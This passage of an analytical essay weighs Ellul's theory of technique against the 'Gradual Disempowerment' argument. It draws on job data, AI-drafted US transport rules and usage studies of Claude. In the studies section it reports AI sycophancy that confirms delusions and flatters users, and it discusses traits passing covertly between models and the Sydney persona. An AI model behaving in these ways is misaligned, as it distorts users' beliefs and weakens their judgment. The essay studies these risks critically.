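Recent figures from the United States bear mostly on the first two steps of the chain. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report on a study by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. The study found about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than if the trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued. That gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer people, not because they dismissed workers.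 White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

The researchers say that AI may not explain the whole gap, since interest rates rose and companies had overhired heavily during the pandemic. The size of the gap also depends on the assumption that office work would have kept growing as it did before 2020, which was not guaranteed. But other evidence suggests AI plays a part. In industries that use it widely, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while the share in the economy as a whole hardly changed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among the new graduates most exposed to AI. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying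 industries.

The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) adds that finance, information and business services account for over 40% of US GDP and have kept growing while losing jobs. This is consistent with both the start of the chain and ordinary productivity growth. Guastella (2026), in *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?*, discusses another Burning Glass analysis, which suggests that people without degrees may have their best job market in years. So far, the American economy seems to need fewer office workers but not fewer people overall.

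A loss of jobs can weaken people's position even before they lose their income. Irwin and Brown quote Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents and wants the government to aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments. He argues that workers with several job offers can demand better wages and conditions. A graduate with one offer or none has to accept what she can get. This supports the link between work and bargaining power with a single employer, but not the last step of the chain, which is about power over governments.

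Employment figures are a poor guide to how much political influence a group has. Farming employed about one American worker in eight in 1950 and employs fewer than one in fifty now, yet farmers still get large subsidies from Congress every year. They are well organised, they own land, and several thinly populated farm states have as many senators as California. Office workers who lose their jobs may have none of these advantages, or they may become a formidable political movement, and we could not tell which from the number of jobs lost.

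Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. That would show how far production still depends on people, but not whose preferences shape policy. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure this in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They compared public opinion with government action on 1,779 policy questions between 1981 and 2002, and found that average citizens had almost no influence independent of the rich and of organised interests. Critics replied in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that the middle class and the rich agree on about nine questions in ten, and that the rich win only slightly more than half of the rest. If Gilens and Page are right, average Americans had little say over policy even when the economy needed nearly all of them, which would support Ellul's argument much more than that of Kulveit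 and colleagues.

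## How political decisions and culture pass out of human control

Even a government that wants to please voters needs someone to tell it what is possible. In 1954, Ellul thought the economists, engineers and civil servants who did this had already taken over most of the politician's job. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to take over that work from the experts.

### Politicians and technicians

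In his discussion of the state in the fourth chapter of *The Technological Society*, Ellul argued that politicians no longer have a real choice. In theory, the politician chooses the ends and the technicians work out the means. But in Ellul's account, once the technicians have done their work well, they usually call only one solution reasonable. A politician who chooses another will carry the blame alone if it fails, so he signs what they have prepared.

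Ellul thought the public had even less say. He doubted that economic planners would provide pastry shops because people wanted them if that meant giving up other uses of flour. The technicians would decide first, he wrote, and "consult" public opinion afterwards. France had recently done something similar when the government adopted its first postwar plan in 1947 without a vote in parliament. The plan put coal, steel and tractors ahead of housing and consumer goods.

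Voters can still overturn the technicians' solution if they dislike it enough. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, Dutch engineers planned to dam the Eastern Scheldt, a large sea inlet, which would have ended its oyster and mussel fishing. Fishermen and environmental groups campaigned against the dam, and in the 1970s the government chose a barrier with gates that close only in storms, though it cost far more and took until 1986 to finish. The dam had been the only reasonable solution until the engineers were also asked to preserve the inlet's marine life.

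In the milder future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, politicians also keep their formal authority. But AI drafts and explains laws for them, advises them on which laws to pass, and does much of the work of applying those laws. This is very close to Ellul's picture, with AI in place of the technicians.

Replacing human experts with AI could make it harder for politicians to check the advice they receive. A minister who doubts her own economists can ask others, and many parliaments employ researchers to check what ministries tell them. If the ministry, the opposition and the universities all consult the same two or three AI models, she may get the same answer from all of them.

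Human officials can also refuse orders, which Kulveit and colleagues list among the reasons governments will want to replace them. AI systems that a government controls do not take bribes, build up power of their own or resist a policy out of conviction. Replacing officials with these systems would remove the most principled officials as well as the corrupt ones.

### A transport department drafts rules with AI

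The American news organisation ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation, whose work includes setting safety rules for aircraft, cars and pipelines, planned to draft regulations with Google's AI model Gemini. Officials apparently believed that AI could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a rule, according to Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*. Particle.news' *Trump Administration Moves to Use Google's Gemini to Draft Transportation Rules* adds that they wanted a first draft in about 20 minutes and a proposal ready for White House review in about a month. The department's top lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, told staff that rules only had to be "good enough".

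This reverses the roles in Ellul's account, in which technicians insisted on the best method and left the politician nothing to decide. Here, political appointees asked for speed and volume, and the department's own legal and policy experts stood to lose influence. *Wildly irresponsible*, a news article about the plan, repeats ProPublica's finding that staff would eventually only monitor "AI-to-AI interactions". At least at first, such a change would move power from many officials to a few rather than from people to machines.

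A government lawyer who reviews an AI-written regulation can send it back only if she sees what is wrong with it. AutoConnectedCar's *USDOT Plans on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Write Regulations* (2026) reports that at a demonstration in December 2025, Gemini produced a draft within minutes but often left out text that the law requires. An experienced lawyer will notice missing text, but she is much less likely to notice that a plausible estimate of how many crashes a new brake standard would prevent is twice as high as it should be.

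Her power to refuse therefore depends on how the department uses the time it saves. Suppose an office writes 20 rules a year and spends 800 hours on each, or 16,000 hours in all. If AI does 90% of the work, people need to spend only 80 hours on each rule. The office could write the same 20 rules and spend the remaining 14,400 hours checking them, or it could write 200 rules at 80 hours each. According to Particle.news, Zerzan said the department's leaders were "flooding the zone", which suggests they preferred the second option.

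People outside the department can object too. American law generally requires agencies to publish proposed rules, invite comments and answer the important ones. But agencies are developing AI tools to sort those comments, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). If citizens use AI to write their comments, the public and the government could argue over a rule with people on either side reading very little of the argument.

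The courts are probably the strongest check. In 1981 the same department scrapped a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Two years later the Supreme Court ruled that the department had not justified its decision, partly because it had never considered requiring airbags alone. Judges could treat a careless AI-drafted rule the same way. But they can hear only a limited number of cases, and AI can easily write pages of reasons for the rules it drafts.

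### Propaganda and amusement

Officials and judges can refuse only what they still think is wrong, so it also matters who shapes their opinions. Ellul discussed this in his fifth chapter, on "human techniques", his term for methods of changing people rather than things. He thought modern life, with its noise, crowded cities and repetitive work timed by the clock, was more than people could easily bear. Schools, career guidance, sport, propaganda and amusement help them bear it. Ellul did not deny that these often make people happier, but he objected that they fit people to a way of life nobody had chosen for them.

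In Ellul's account, propaganda combined the techniques of press, radio and film, which could reach millions of people, with those of psychology, which could help propagandists work out what would move them. He thought its most lasting effect was to weaken people's ability to judge for themselves, and that this would happen just as surely when the cause was good.

Amusement works more gently. A factory worker who spends the evening at the cinema forgets the day and can face the next one. Nazi Germany's leisure organisation, Strength Through Joy, offered cheap holidays and concerts to workers whose unions the regime had destroyed, partly in the hope that they would work harder. But amusement can have the same effect without anyone planning it. The film company wants to sell tickets, the worker wants to escape for two hours, and the employer gets a more willing worker without paying for the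 film.

Later research suggests that Ellul overestimated how easily propaganda changes minds. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on American election campaigns and found that advertising and canvassing had no effect on average on how people voted in general elections. Maja Adena and co-authors (2015) found that Nazi radio worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism and backfired in places without one. A defender of Ellul could reply that election campaigns compete with one another, and that an experiment with a few weeks of leaflets cannot test his main worry, which was messages that surround people all their lives.

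### Ideas without human hosts

Until now, the competing cultural variants that Kulveit and colleagues describe have needed people to adopt them and pass them on. Ideas that helped a community, such as a good recipe or a way to settle disputes, tended to spread with it. Harmful ideas could spread too, but an idea that destroyed its believers eventually had no one left to spread it.

The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, had several thousand American members in the mid-nineteenth century. They could grow only by attracting converts and taking in children, and a handful remain today. The limit can also take effect very late. In 1856 and 1857, many Xhosa people in southern Africa killed their cattle because of a prophecy that the dead would rise and bring new herds. Perhaps 40,000 people starved.

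AI could remove even this late limit, because AI systems can create ideas, pass them on and select among them. A doctrine that ruined everyone who believed it might keep circulating among these systems. It might also change faster than people could learn to resist it. Kulveit and colleagues compare the caution people have slowly developed towards spam and social media to antibodies, and expect AI to produce subtler dangers before society has developed similar defences against them.

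A culture of machines would still need electricity, and somebody has to pay for it. As long as the money comes from customers who want something in return, ideas that drive them away will lose funding. The cultural argument is therefore much weaker if people keep their economic power.

People still did most of the spreading of Sydney, a chatbot personality that later models can imitate. A *New York Times* journalist published a long conversation in which Sydney declared its love for him, and readers shared it because it was funny and alarming. Only the later imitation happened without anyone wanting it. Kulveit and colleagues note that Sydney has done little harm and that companies now usually adjust their models to stop it from reappearing. People could still suppress this variant because they had noticed it.

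People might not notice some of the traits that AI models pass to one another. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and co-authors gave an AI model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although a person checking the lists would have found nothing about owls to remove. The effect disappeared when the two had different base models, so a trait could not pass this way between just any two companies' systems.

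AI companions spread because people like them. Few people can get unlimited affection and patience from others, and AI can supply both at any hour. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to adopt AI friends, therapists and romantic partners even where each conversation is worse than one with a human.

Companies that sell companions still need their customers, however. In February 2023 the makers of Replika, a companion app, stopped it from having erotic conversations. Many users were distraught and protested. They depended on a product that the company could alter overnight, but they had enough influence to make the company restore the feature for existing customers within weeks. Ellul would probably have classed Replika with the cinema, as an amusement that makes a hard life bearable.

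Ellul's human techniques exist because the system needs people. Workers have to be fit to work and soldiers have to be willing to fight, which puts some limit on how badly the system can treat them. Kulveit and colleagues expect culture to stop depending on people, and then nobody would need to keep them fit to work, willing to fight or entertained.

"Gradual Disempowerment" does not hold to this view throughout. It also imagines AI-made entertainment so compelling that it directs "human energy towards goals useful to the AI systems", which implies that people would still be useful. The two ideas could apply to different periods. Companies and governments have good reason to win people over while people can still vote, strike and choose what to buy. That reason would weaken once people lost these powers, and Ellul's techniques might then fall out of use.

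### How the domains affect one another

Ellul thought that one technique necessarily leads to others. Machines led to large factories, which drew people into cities. Cities then needed transport, police and an organised food supply, and city life was hard enough to create a demand for mass amusement. He thought that techniques form a single whole, a property he called monism, so nobody could keep one part and refuse the rest. For example, he argued that the police need to know about everyone to catch criminals efficiently, so he regarded surveillance of innocent people as part of the technique, not an abuse of it.

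Kulveit and colleagues link the domains by showing how power in one can bring power in another. Money can buy policy, and policy can shape culture. Something like this happened with American children's television. In 1984 the federal broadcasting regulator dropped its limits on advertising during children's programmes, and broadcasters welcomed the change. Cartoons based on toys multiplied, and many children's favourite stories became advertisements. Parents' groups objected for years, and in 1990 Congress restored limits on advertising time.

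Kulveit and colleagues argue that the remedy people usually hope for, in which one domain corrects another as Congress did in that case, may only move the problem. A government strong enough to keep harmful AI content away from its citizens can also decide what else they may see. Giving voters more control over the government would reduce that danger, but AI-made culture would then have more influence on policy by shaping what voters want.

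Losses of economic and political influence can reinforce each other without ending in collapse. Suppose that people lose one point of economic influence, and that each point lost in either area removes half a point in the other. The economic losses shrink with each round, from 1 to 0.25 to about 0.06, and add up to 1/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.3 points. If each point lost instead removes 0.9 points in the other area, the total is about 5.3 points. If it removes one point or more, the losses continue until no influence remains. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think that these links exist, but they do not estimate their strength.

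In principle, researchers could make such estimates. If the argument is right, AI companies should win more political battles as their profits grow, and public attitudes should then move in their favour. If job losses instead lead voters to elect governments that successfully tax and restrict AI, the economy's effect on politics is the opposite of what the argument predicts. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking how much popular content people still make, how many people have close relationships with AI, and how complex legislation becomes. Legislative complexity is a poor measure, because tax law was too complicated for most people long before AI.

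Monism is harder to test. No observation could show that techniques lack a common character, because Ellul did not say what a technique without that character would look like. His claim that adopting one technique necessarily leads to adopting others is testable, but it is too strong. Canada has nuclear power but has not built a bomb. Policing in divided Germany is another exception. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time employees for 16 million people, while West Germany had better computers but no secret police on that scale.

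### What usage studies have measured

Nobody has measured how much influence people have lost over a whole culture, but researchers have evidence from individual conversations. The largest study is *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, two co-authors of *Gradual Disempowerment*. They used AI to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025.

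The researchers call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that are not authentically theirs, or act against their own values. Someone's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for a conversation to push the user in one of these directions. They rated the potential as severe if, for example, the AI confirmed a delusion about a government plot, or the user handed over decisions in many parts of life. They also looked for signs of actual harm, such as expressions of regret.

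The table takes the rates of actual harm from the study and the rounded severe rates from *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, a summary of the study.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The last figure for actions can exceed the severe rate because the researchers also looked for actual harm in conversations with moderate potential. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message that the AI wrote, and later told the AI things like "it wasn't me". Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. In software development, which made up about 40% of all use, it was below 1%.

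Rates as low as those in the table are sensitive to false alarms. If the AI classifier wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as a severe distortion of reality, its mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the cases in that row. In a check, over 95% of its ratings came within one level of the human rating, but the scale has only four levels. Other errors lower the rates, because people who regret following the AI's advice may never return to tell it, and the researchers saw each conversation on its own. They warn against treating their figures as precise, and they studied only one company's product.

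The definition also leaves out much of what the gradual disempowerment argument is about. A government lawyer who approves a sound AI-drafted rule believes nothing false and acts on her own values, so by this measure she has lost nothing. If every official did the same every day, the measured rate would be zero even though people were no longer writing the rules.

To track changes over time, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025. The researchers could not tell why. New models came out around then, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

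Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, but not when they seemed to have come to believe something false, presumably because they had not noticed the error. This fits Ellul's argument in his later book *Propaganda* (1962) that people are partly accomplices in propaganda because they want someone to explain a confusing world and tell them they are right.

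Such ratings could do lasting damage if companies train AI on them. The researchers tested a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training, on 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers. They had Claude write 32 answers to each prompt and examined the ones that scored highest. Choosing by score did not much change how common disempowering answers were. Training with this model would therefore neither strongly encourage them nor get rid of them.

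Unlike records of conversations, experiments can show what users would have done without the AI. Myra Cheng and co-authors ran such experiments for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They found that 11 AI models endorsed users' behaviour about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 people, participants who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. These participants also trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

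Users may see things differently. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in depth and concluded that people's use of AI depends on how much more capable of acting it makes them feel. Sometimes that feeling is surely correct. A tenant who recovers her deposit with an AI-written letter has more power over her landlord than before. But a man whose chatbot confirms his mistaken belief that his neighbours are spying on him may feel just as capable, so researchers also need to study what happens to users afterwards.

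Outside researchers have begun to get some access to the companies' data. Anthropic ran analyses for Stanford and Oxford, each on about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic paid for the work, and its legal and privacy teams reviewed the plans beforehand. The conversations came only from individual users, not business accounts, so the results cannot show how far companies and public offices rely on AI for decisions.

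## Which of Ellul's predictions failed, and why

Researchers have only a few years of data on how AI affects people's judgment, but Ellul's forecasts have had about seventy years to come true. In *The Technological Bluff*, published in French in 1988, he wrote that events had confirmed his first book on technique "in its entirety" and that he had nothing to correct.

A few pages later, Ellul corrected his 1977 prediction that computers would not improve much more because they were already fast enough. Scientists had since needed machines a thousand times more powerful. He would have done better to trust his own law of geometric progression. In this case he had expected too little technical progress, but his larger mistakes were mostly to expect too much.

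### What could have proved him wrong

In the foreword to the 1964 American edition, Ellul said he was describing a probable future, not fate. He named three things that could invalidate the forecast. A general war might leave no technological society behind. Enough people might see the threat to their personal and spiritual lives and decide to assert their freedom. Or God might intervene to change the direction of history or human nature. Ellul left the last two out of his analysis because, he said, they lay outside sociology.

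The war condition is easy to check, since everyone would know if it had happened. Nobody can check for divine intervention, so it could excuse any failed prediction, though Ellul doesn't seem to have used it that way. The condition about human freedom is a bigger problem. If a government banned a new technique after large protests, Ellul could say that people had woken up, as he hoped they would, and that the ban therefore doesn't count against him. Testing that claim would require evidence of an awakening other than the ban itself. For example, most Germans who opposed nuclear power kept their cars and computers, so they were rejecting one technique and not the pursuit of efficiency.

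Calling a forecast probable also protects it from refutation, but only partly. Suppose Ellul had given each of four forecasts an 80% chance. If they were independent, the chance of all four failing would be 1 in 625. They were not independent, because they all assumed that efficient methods overcome every obstacle. If several failed, that assumption would be the first thing to doubt. Ellul's forecasts can therefore still be tested, despite his qualifications, wherever he named a clear result or a deadline.

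### Four forecasts from 1954

Ellul predicted that the automatism of technique would crush capitalism and that planning would replace it. This was reasonable at the time, when the Soviet economy was growing fast, France had a national plan, and many Western economists were impressed. But China began to bring back markets in 1978, the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and France abolished its planning commission in 2006. By the 1980s Ellul was using Soviet planning as his most vivid example of how trying to organise everything rationally produces irrational results.

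Planning did spread inside companies. Walmart's head office, for example, plans the supply of goods to thousands of shops. But Walmart belongs to shareholders and competes with other retailers, so the example supports Ellul's forecast about planning and not his forecast about capitalism.

He also thought, wrongly, that machines would soon replace the worker's effort completely. The United States had about 60 million people in work in 1954 and about 161 million in 2024. If he meant only muscular effort, he was closer to the truth, because cranes and containers now do most of what gangs of dockers used to do. But nurses still lift patients and builders still carry bricks.

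Ellul predicted that technique would destroy the Buddhist way of life in Asia within two or three generations. That period is nearly over, and the way of life has declined in some places but has not disappeared. The Pew Research Center estimated that there were 324 million Buddhists in 2020, about 5% fewer than in 2010, and in Japan temples are closing as villages empty. But most Thais are still Buddhists, and many Thai men still spend a few weeks or months as monks. The worst destruction came from governments that set out to destroy the religion. The Khmer Rouge killed or defrocked nearly all of Cambodia's monks in the 1970s, and monastic life revived after they lost power.

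His claim that it was already too late to limit technique is harder to judge, because he kept changing the date. In the foreword to *The Technological Bluff*, he recalled his 1954 book as a warning that came in time for France but too late for the United States. In the 1970s he had thought computers might help people direct technical growth by tracing harmful effects back to their causes. Later he saw another chance if small computers arrived together with a decentralised kind of socialism. He gave people a few years at most to take it. By 1986 he believed this chance had gone too, and wrote that "the game is lost". He had announced several last chances over thirty years, and he probably misjudged at least some of them.

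### The year 2000

The predictions most often quoted from Ellul are in the last chapter of the American edition, but most of them were made by American and Soviet scientists. In 1960 the French magazine *L'Express* published the scientists' forecasts for the year 2000, and Ellul summarised the forecasts to mock them.

| What the scientists expected by 2000 | What had happened |
|---|---|
| Trips to the moon are commonplace | Twelve people had walked on it, the last in 1972 |
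| People live in artificial satellites | A few astronauts at a time did |
| All food is synthetic | Farmers still grew nearly all of it |
| World population has quadrupled and stopped growing | It had doubled to about 6 billion and was still growing |
| Disease and famine are gone | Smallpox was gone, but North Korea had just had a famine |
| Electronic banks send knowledge straight to the nervous system | The electronic banks existed, but people had to read what was in them |
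| Natural reproduction is forbidden | Fertility clinics helped people who wanted children |

Counting these failures against Ellul would be unfair, because he called the scientists naive. But he doubted their wisdom more than their technical ability. He complained that they never explained what these advances were for, or how society would get through the upheaval before they arrived.

Ellul thought that only a worldwide totalitarian dictatorship could give technique its full scope and also deal with the unemployment and other troubles it would cause. Strictly, this was a claim about what the scientists' golden age would require, and it remains untested because that age did not arrive. But it was a poor guide to where politics was going. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political rights, counted 120 electoral democracies among the world's 192 countries in 2000.

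### Four techniques that people gave up

Ellul's law that technical progress is irreversible allows a better method to replace an older one. An exception would be a technique that people abandoned even though it did something better than whatever they used afterwards. Four cases come close, and they differ in how much people lost by giving the technique up.

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and an international convention banning such weapons took effect in 1975. These weapons could kill civilians very efficiently. The World Health Organization estimated in 1970 that 50 kilograms of anthrax, released upwind of a city of five million, could kill about 100,000 people. They were much less useful for winning a battle, since they take days to work, depend on the wind and may infect the attacker's own troops. The United States also had nuclear weapons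 to deter an attack.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, as Ellul would have expected of a rival. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, and in 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. But the secret weapons did not help the Soviet Union displace its rivals, and when Western governments learned from a defector in 1989 how large the programme was, the United States did not restart its own. The convention had no inspectors, so inspection cannot explain American restraint. Disgust at the weapons and their low military value probably mattered more.

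Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants can inherit. Ellul asked in *The Technological Bluff* who could say no to genetic engineering. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison. China then made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. In a 2020 survey of national policies, Françoise Baylis and co-authors found that 75 countries prohibited pregnancies from such embryos and none expressly allowed them. No other scientist announced a similar birth for the next several years.

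The ban has deprived parents of little so far, because clinics could already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm, and couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Ellul could say that the better technique won. His theory would face a harder test if editing could give children something that choosing among embryos cannot, such as very strong protection against heart disease. Some investors are betting that it can. In 2025 the American company Preventive raised about $30 million to study editing.

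Germany's exit from nuclear power is the best evidence against Ellul, because Germans gave up a technology that worked. Reactors supplied more than a fifth of the country's electricity in 2010, when the government had just extended their operating lives. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the same government reversed itself, and parliament voted to close them all by 2022. The last three shut in April 2023, after a short delay because of the war in Ukraine.

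Running Germany's existing reactors was more efficient than burning coal, if efficiency means cheap power with little pollution. Coal replaced part of the reactors' output, and the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Supporters of the nuclear exit gave more weight to the risk of a rare catastrophe and to waste that stays dangerous for thousands of years. France kept getting most of its electricity from reactors. German industry complained about energy prices, but Germany remained Europe's largest economy.

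A law that bound every electricity company kept the decision in place. After a while demolition did too, because a reactor that engineers have started to take apart is very expensive to bring back. As companies build the grid around other sources, the dependence of techniques on one another can also protect a decision to abandon one, though Ellul thought it would prevent people from abandoning any. A follower of Ellul would add that many of those sources are wind turbines and solar panels, which are techniques too, but closing working reactors is still a reversal.

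The end of supersonic passenger flight had much less to do with law. Concorde crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, half the usual time, from the 1970s until British Airways and Air France withdrew it in 2003. It burned several times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary airliner, and rules against sonic booms kept it off most routes over land. A crash near Paris in 2000 killed 113 people and made its finances worse. No other supersonic airliner was available to replace it. The Soviet one had carried passengers for less than a year, and the US Congress had stopped paying for an American one in 1971.

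Travellers therefore lost the fastest way to cross an ocean, and decades later they still had nothing as fast. This counts against irreversibility. But it fits automatism quite well if the airlines made the choice and measured efficiency by profit, because the search for efficiency then caused the reversal.

In three of these cases, those who refused gave up little by their own standards, and Germany was rich enough to bear its losses. None of them gave up a decisive military or commercial advantage. Refusals that give up such an advantage may be rare because competitors punish them, as both Ellul and Kulveit and colleagues would predict.

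### An AI model held back for two months

AI offers a shorter case, in which the technique was clearly useful and rivals were close behind. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better than earlier models at hacking into computer systems. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software. The research group Epoch AI judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

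On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to the announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

The restriction was meant to give defenders a temporary head start, so its end after two months does not by itself support an Ellulian claim that technique won. The model released to the public also differed from the one Anthropic held back in April, because it had safeguards meant to allow useful work and block dangerous work. Ellul thought that nobody could separate the good uses of a technique from the bad. Whether he was right depends on how many dangerous requests get through, which the release alone does not show.

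The case fits the 2025 argument better than Ellul's. No law bound Anthropic's competitors, so Anthropic could hold the model back safely only while it was ahead. If Epoch AI's estimate is roughly right, holding it back for two months used up less than a third of that lead. We can't tell from the dates alone whether commercial pressure hastened the release or the safeguards were simply ready.

### What Ellul changed his mind about

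*The Technological Bluff* contains more revisions than are acknowledged in its foreword. Ellul used "bluff" to mean the way politicians, advertisers, journalists and technicians talk about techniques, exaggerating the benefits and hiding the drawbacks until people can imagine no other solution to any problem. He did not mean that techniques fail to work. Hanks and Hanks, in *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, count the bluff as one of Ellul's three main theses about technology, along with autonomy and determinism.

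The idea changes his account of how technique overcomes resistance. He had once thought a dictatorship might be necessary, but now he described an "encirclement" that nobody plans, in which techniques become so ordinary and entertaining that people no longer see what there is to oppose. This describes the spread of the smartphone rather well. But he also thought old reservations and fears were disappearing, and within about ten years European consumers were refusing to eat genetically modified food. The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004.

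Ellul also revised his view of the economy. In 1954 he had described technique as dominating it, but in *The Technological Bluff* he argued that the economy slows technique down. He still thought politics and science sped technique up, because governments pay for research and scientists need ever better instruments. But technical projects had become so expensive that even the United States had to choose among them, and Britain and France had to share the cost of Concorde. A health service, he pointed out, cannot pay for the most advanced surgery for everyone, equip every hospital with lasers and scanners, and also provide enough beds.

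This observation is sensible but very hard to reconcile with automatism. A finance minister choosing between scanners and beds has no single best method to follow, because no measurement can establish how many beds a scanner is worth. Ellul saw that people would have to choose but still insisted that both the acceleration and the braking were "completely beyond our human will or human control".

Ellul was also too quick to dismiss the economic value of space technology. He wrote that it produced nothing consumers could use, but twenty years later millions of drivers were navigating by satellite. His forecast about fragility has held up much better. He argued that large, fast, closely connected systems are fragile, and that one programming error in a modern computer could do incalculable damage. In July 2024, a faulty update from a single security company crashed about 8.5 million computers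 and led airlines to cancel thousands of flights.

Ellul compared society to the ocean when answering people who thought the new machines had changed things. A storm can throw up huge waves while the water a hundred yards down stays calm, and he said lasers and computers had likewise changed the surface but left the technical system as it was. But if new inventions cannot count against his claim about the system, they cannot count in its favour either. Yet Ellul also reminded readers, as a point in his favour, that he had predicted nuclear power in 1950, when people thought him incompetent for doing so.

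His translator, Geoffrey Bromiley, defended him similarly. In the preface to the English edition, he allowed that Ellul might be wrong about some details but said that this should not blind readers to the truth of the general thesis. That is reasonable for one or two details, but the survival of capitalism is more than a detail, since Ellul predicted its end in the book.

Other defenders think critics have misjudged his outlook. At the Santa Barbara conference in 1962, according to The New Atlantis, the radar pioneer Robert Watson-Watt joked that Ellul was gloomy because he had grown up on "a diet of printed paper" while engineers grew up on wood shavings and iron filings. The essay argues that it is unjust to call Ellul a doomsayer, since his other writings give a different impression. The last pages of *The Technological Bluff* partly support this. Ellul says that people are "radically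 determined", then adds "yet not really", because the system keeps growing towards a breakdown and leaves "little cracks of freedom" that individuals can use. He clearly had some hope, but that does not make his forecasts about planning or work more accurate.

A stronger defence is that Ellul came to distinguish the technical system from the society around it, which still contains old customs, beliefs and myths that technique has not absorbed. This distinction easily accounts for Thai monks and German protesters, but it implies that technique dominates much less than he had claimed in 1954.

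### Efficiency on a single scale

The forecast about capitalism failed partly because Ellul assumed planning was more efficient without asking what it was efficient at. Judged by steel output, planning looked like the method of the future, because Soviet planners were good at producing what a ministry could specify. But they were bad at finding out what people wanted, which shopkeepers learn every day from what sells.

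Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on a single scale of efficiency. They come nearest to this error when they infer from the claim that AI will be better than people at nearly every task that it will take over nearly all the work. Chess computers have been stronger than the best human players since the late 1990s, yet people still pay to watch humans play, because they want a contest between people and not only good moves. People may also want some teaching and care to come from other people.

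This is limited comfort, because most customers do not care who packs a parcel or fills in a tax return, as long as it is done quickly and correctly. And a few well-paid chess players, like the contented bakers, have almost no say in the wider economy. The error would therefore undermine a prediction that every job will disappear, but most of the argument about influence would still hold.

### A tendency is not a victory

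Ellul often identified a trend correctly but wrote as if it were already complete, passing over whatever might slow it down. He saw machines taking over heavy work and concluded that the worker's effort would soon be gone. He also saw Asian countries adopting Western techniques and concluded that their religious ways of life would not survive.

In *The Technological Bluff*, Ellul cites a calculation by the French writer Bertrand de Jouvenel that cars would cover the whole of France by 2000 if their number kept growing exponentially. He uses it to argue that unlimited growth is impossible in a limited world, and he doubts that people will be wise enough to stop in time. Growth slowed anyway, largely because most households that wanted a car eventually had one and then mainly bought replacements.

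Kulveit and colleagues are more careful than Ellul, because they describe a risk and not an accomplished fact, and they suggest measurements that could show whether it is growing. But they give no dates. Ellul's prediction of two or three generations was rash, but its time limit allowed people to find out that he was wrong. A prediction that people will "eventually" lose out can't be disproved, however many decades pass without it happening. Kulveit and colleagues could fix this by saying how far their indicators should have moved by, say, 2035 if the argument is right.

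Ellul's mistake gives more reason to doubt the later stages of the scenario in "Gradual Disempowerment" than the early ones. The share of income that goes to wages may well fall as companies adopt AI, just as machines did take over much heavy work. But the process would have to go much further before people could not secure food or shelter, and something may slow it at any point.

### Rules that bind every competitor

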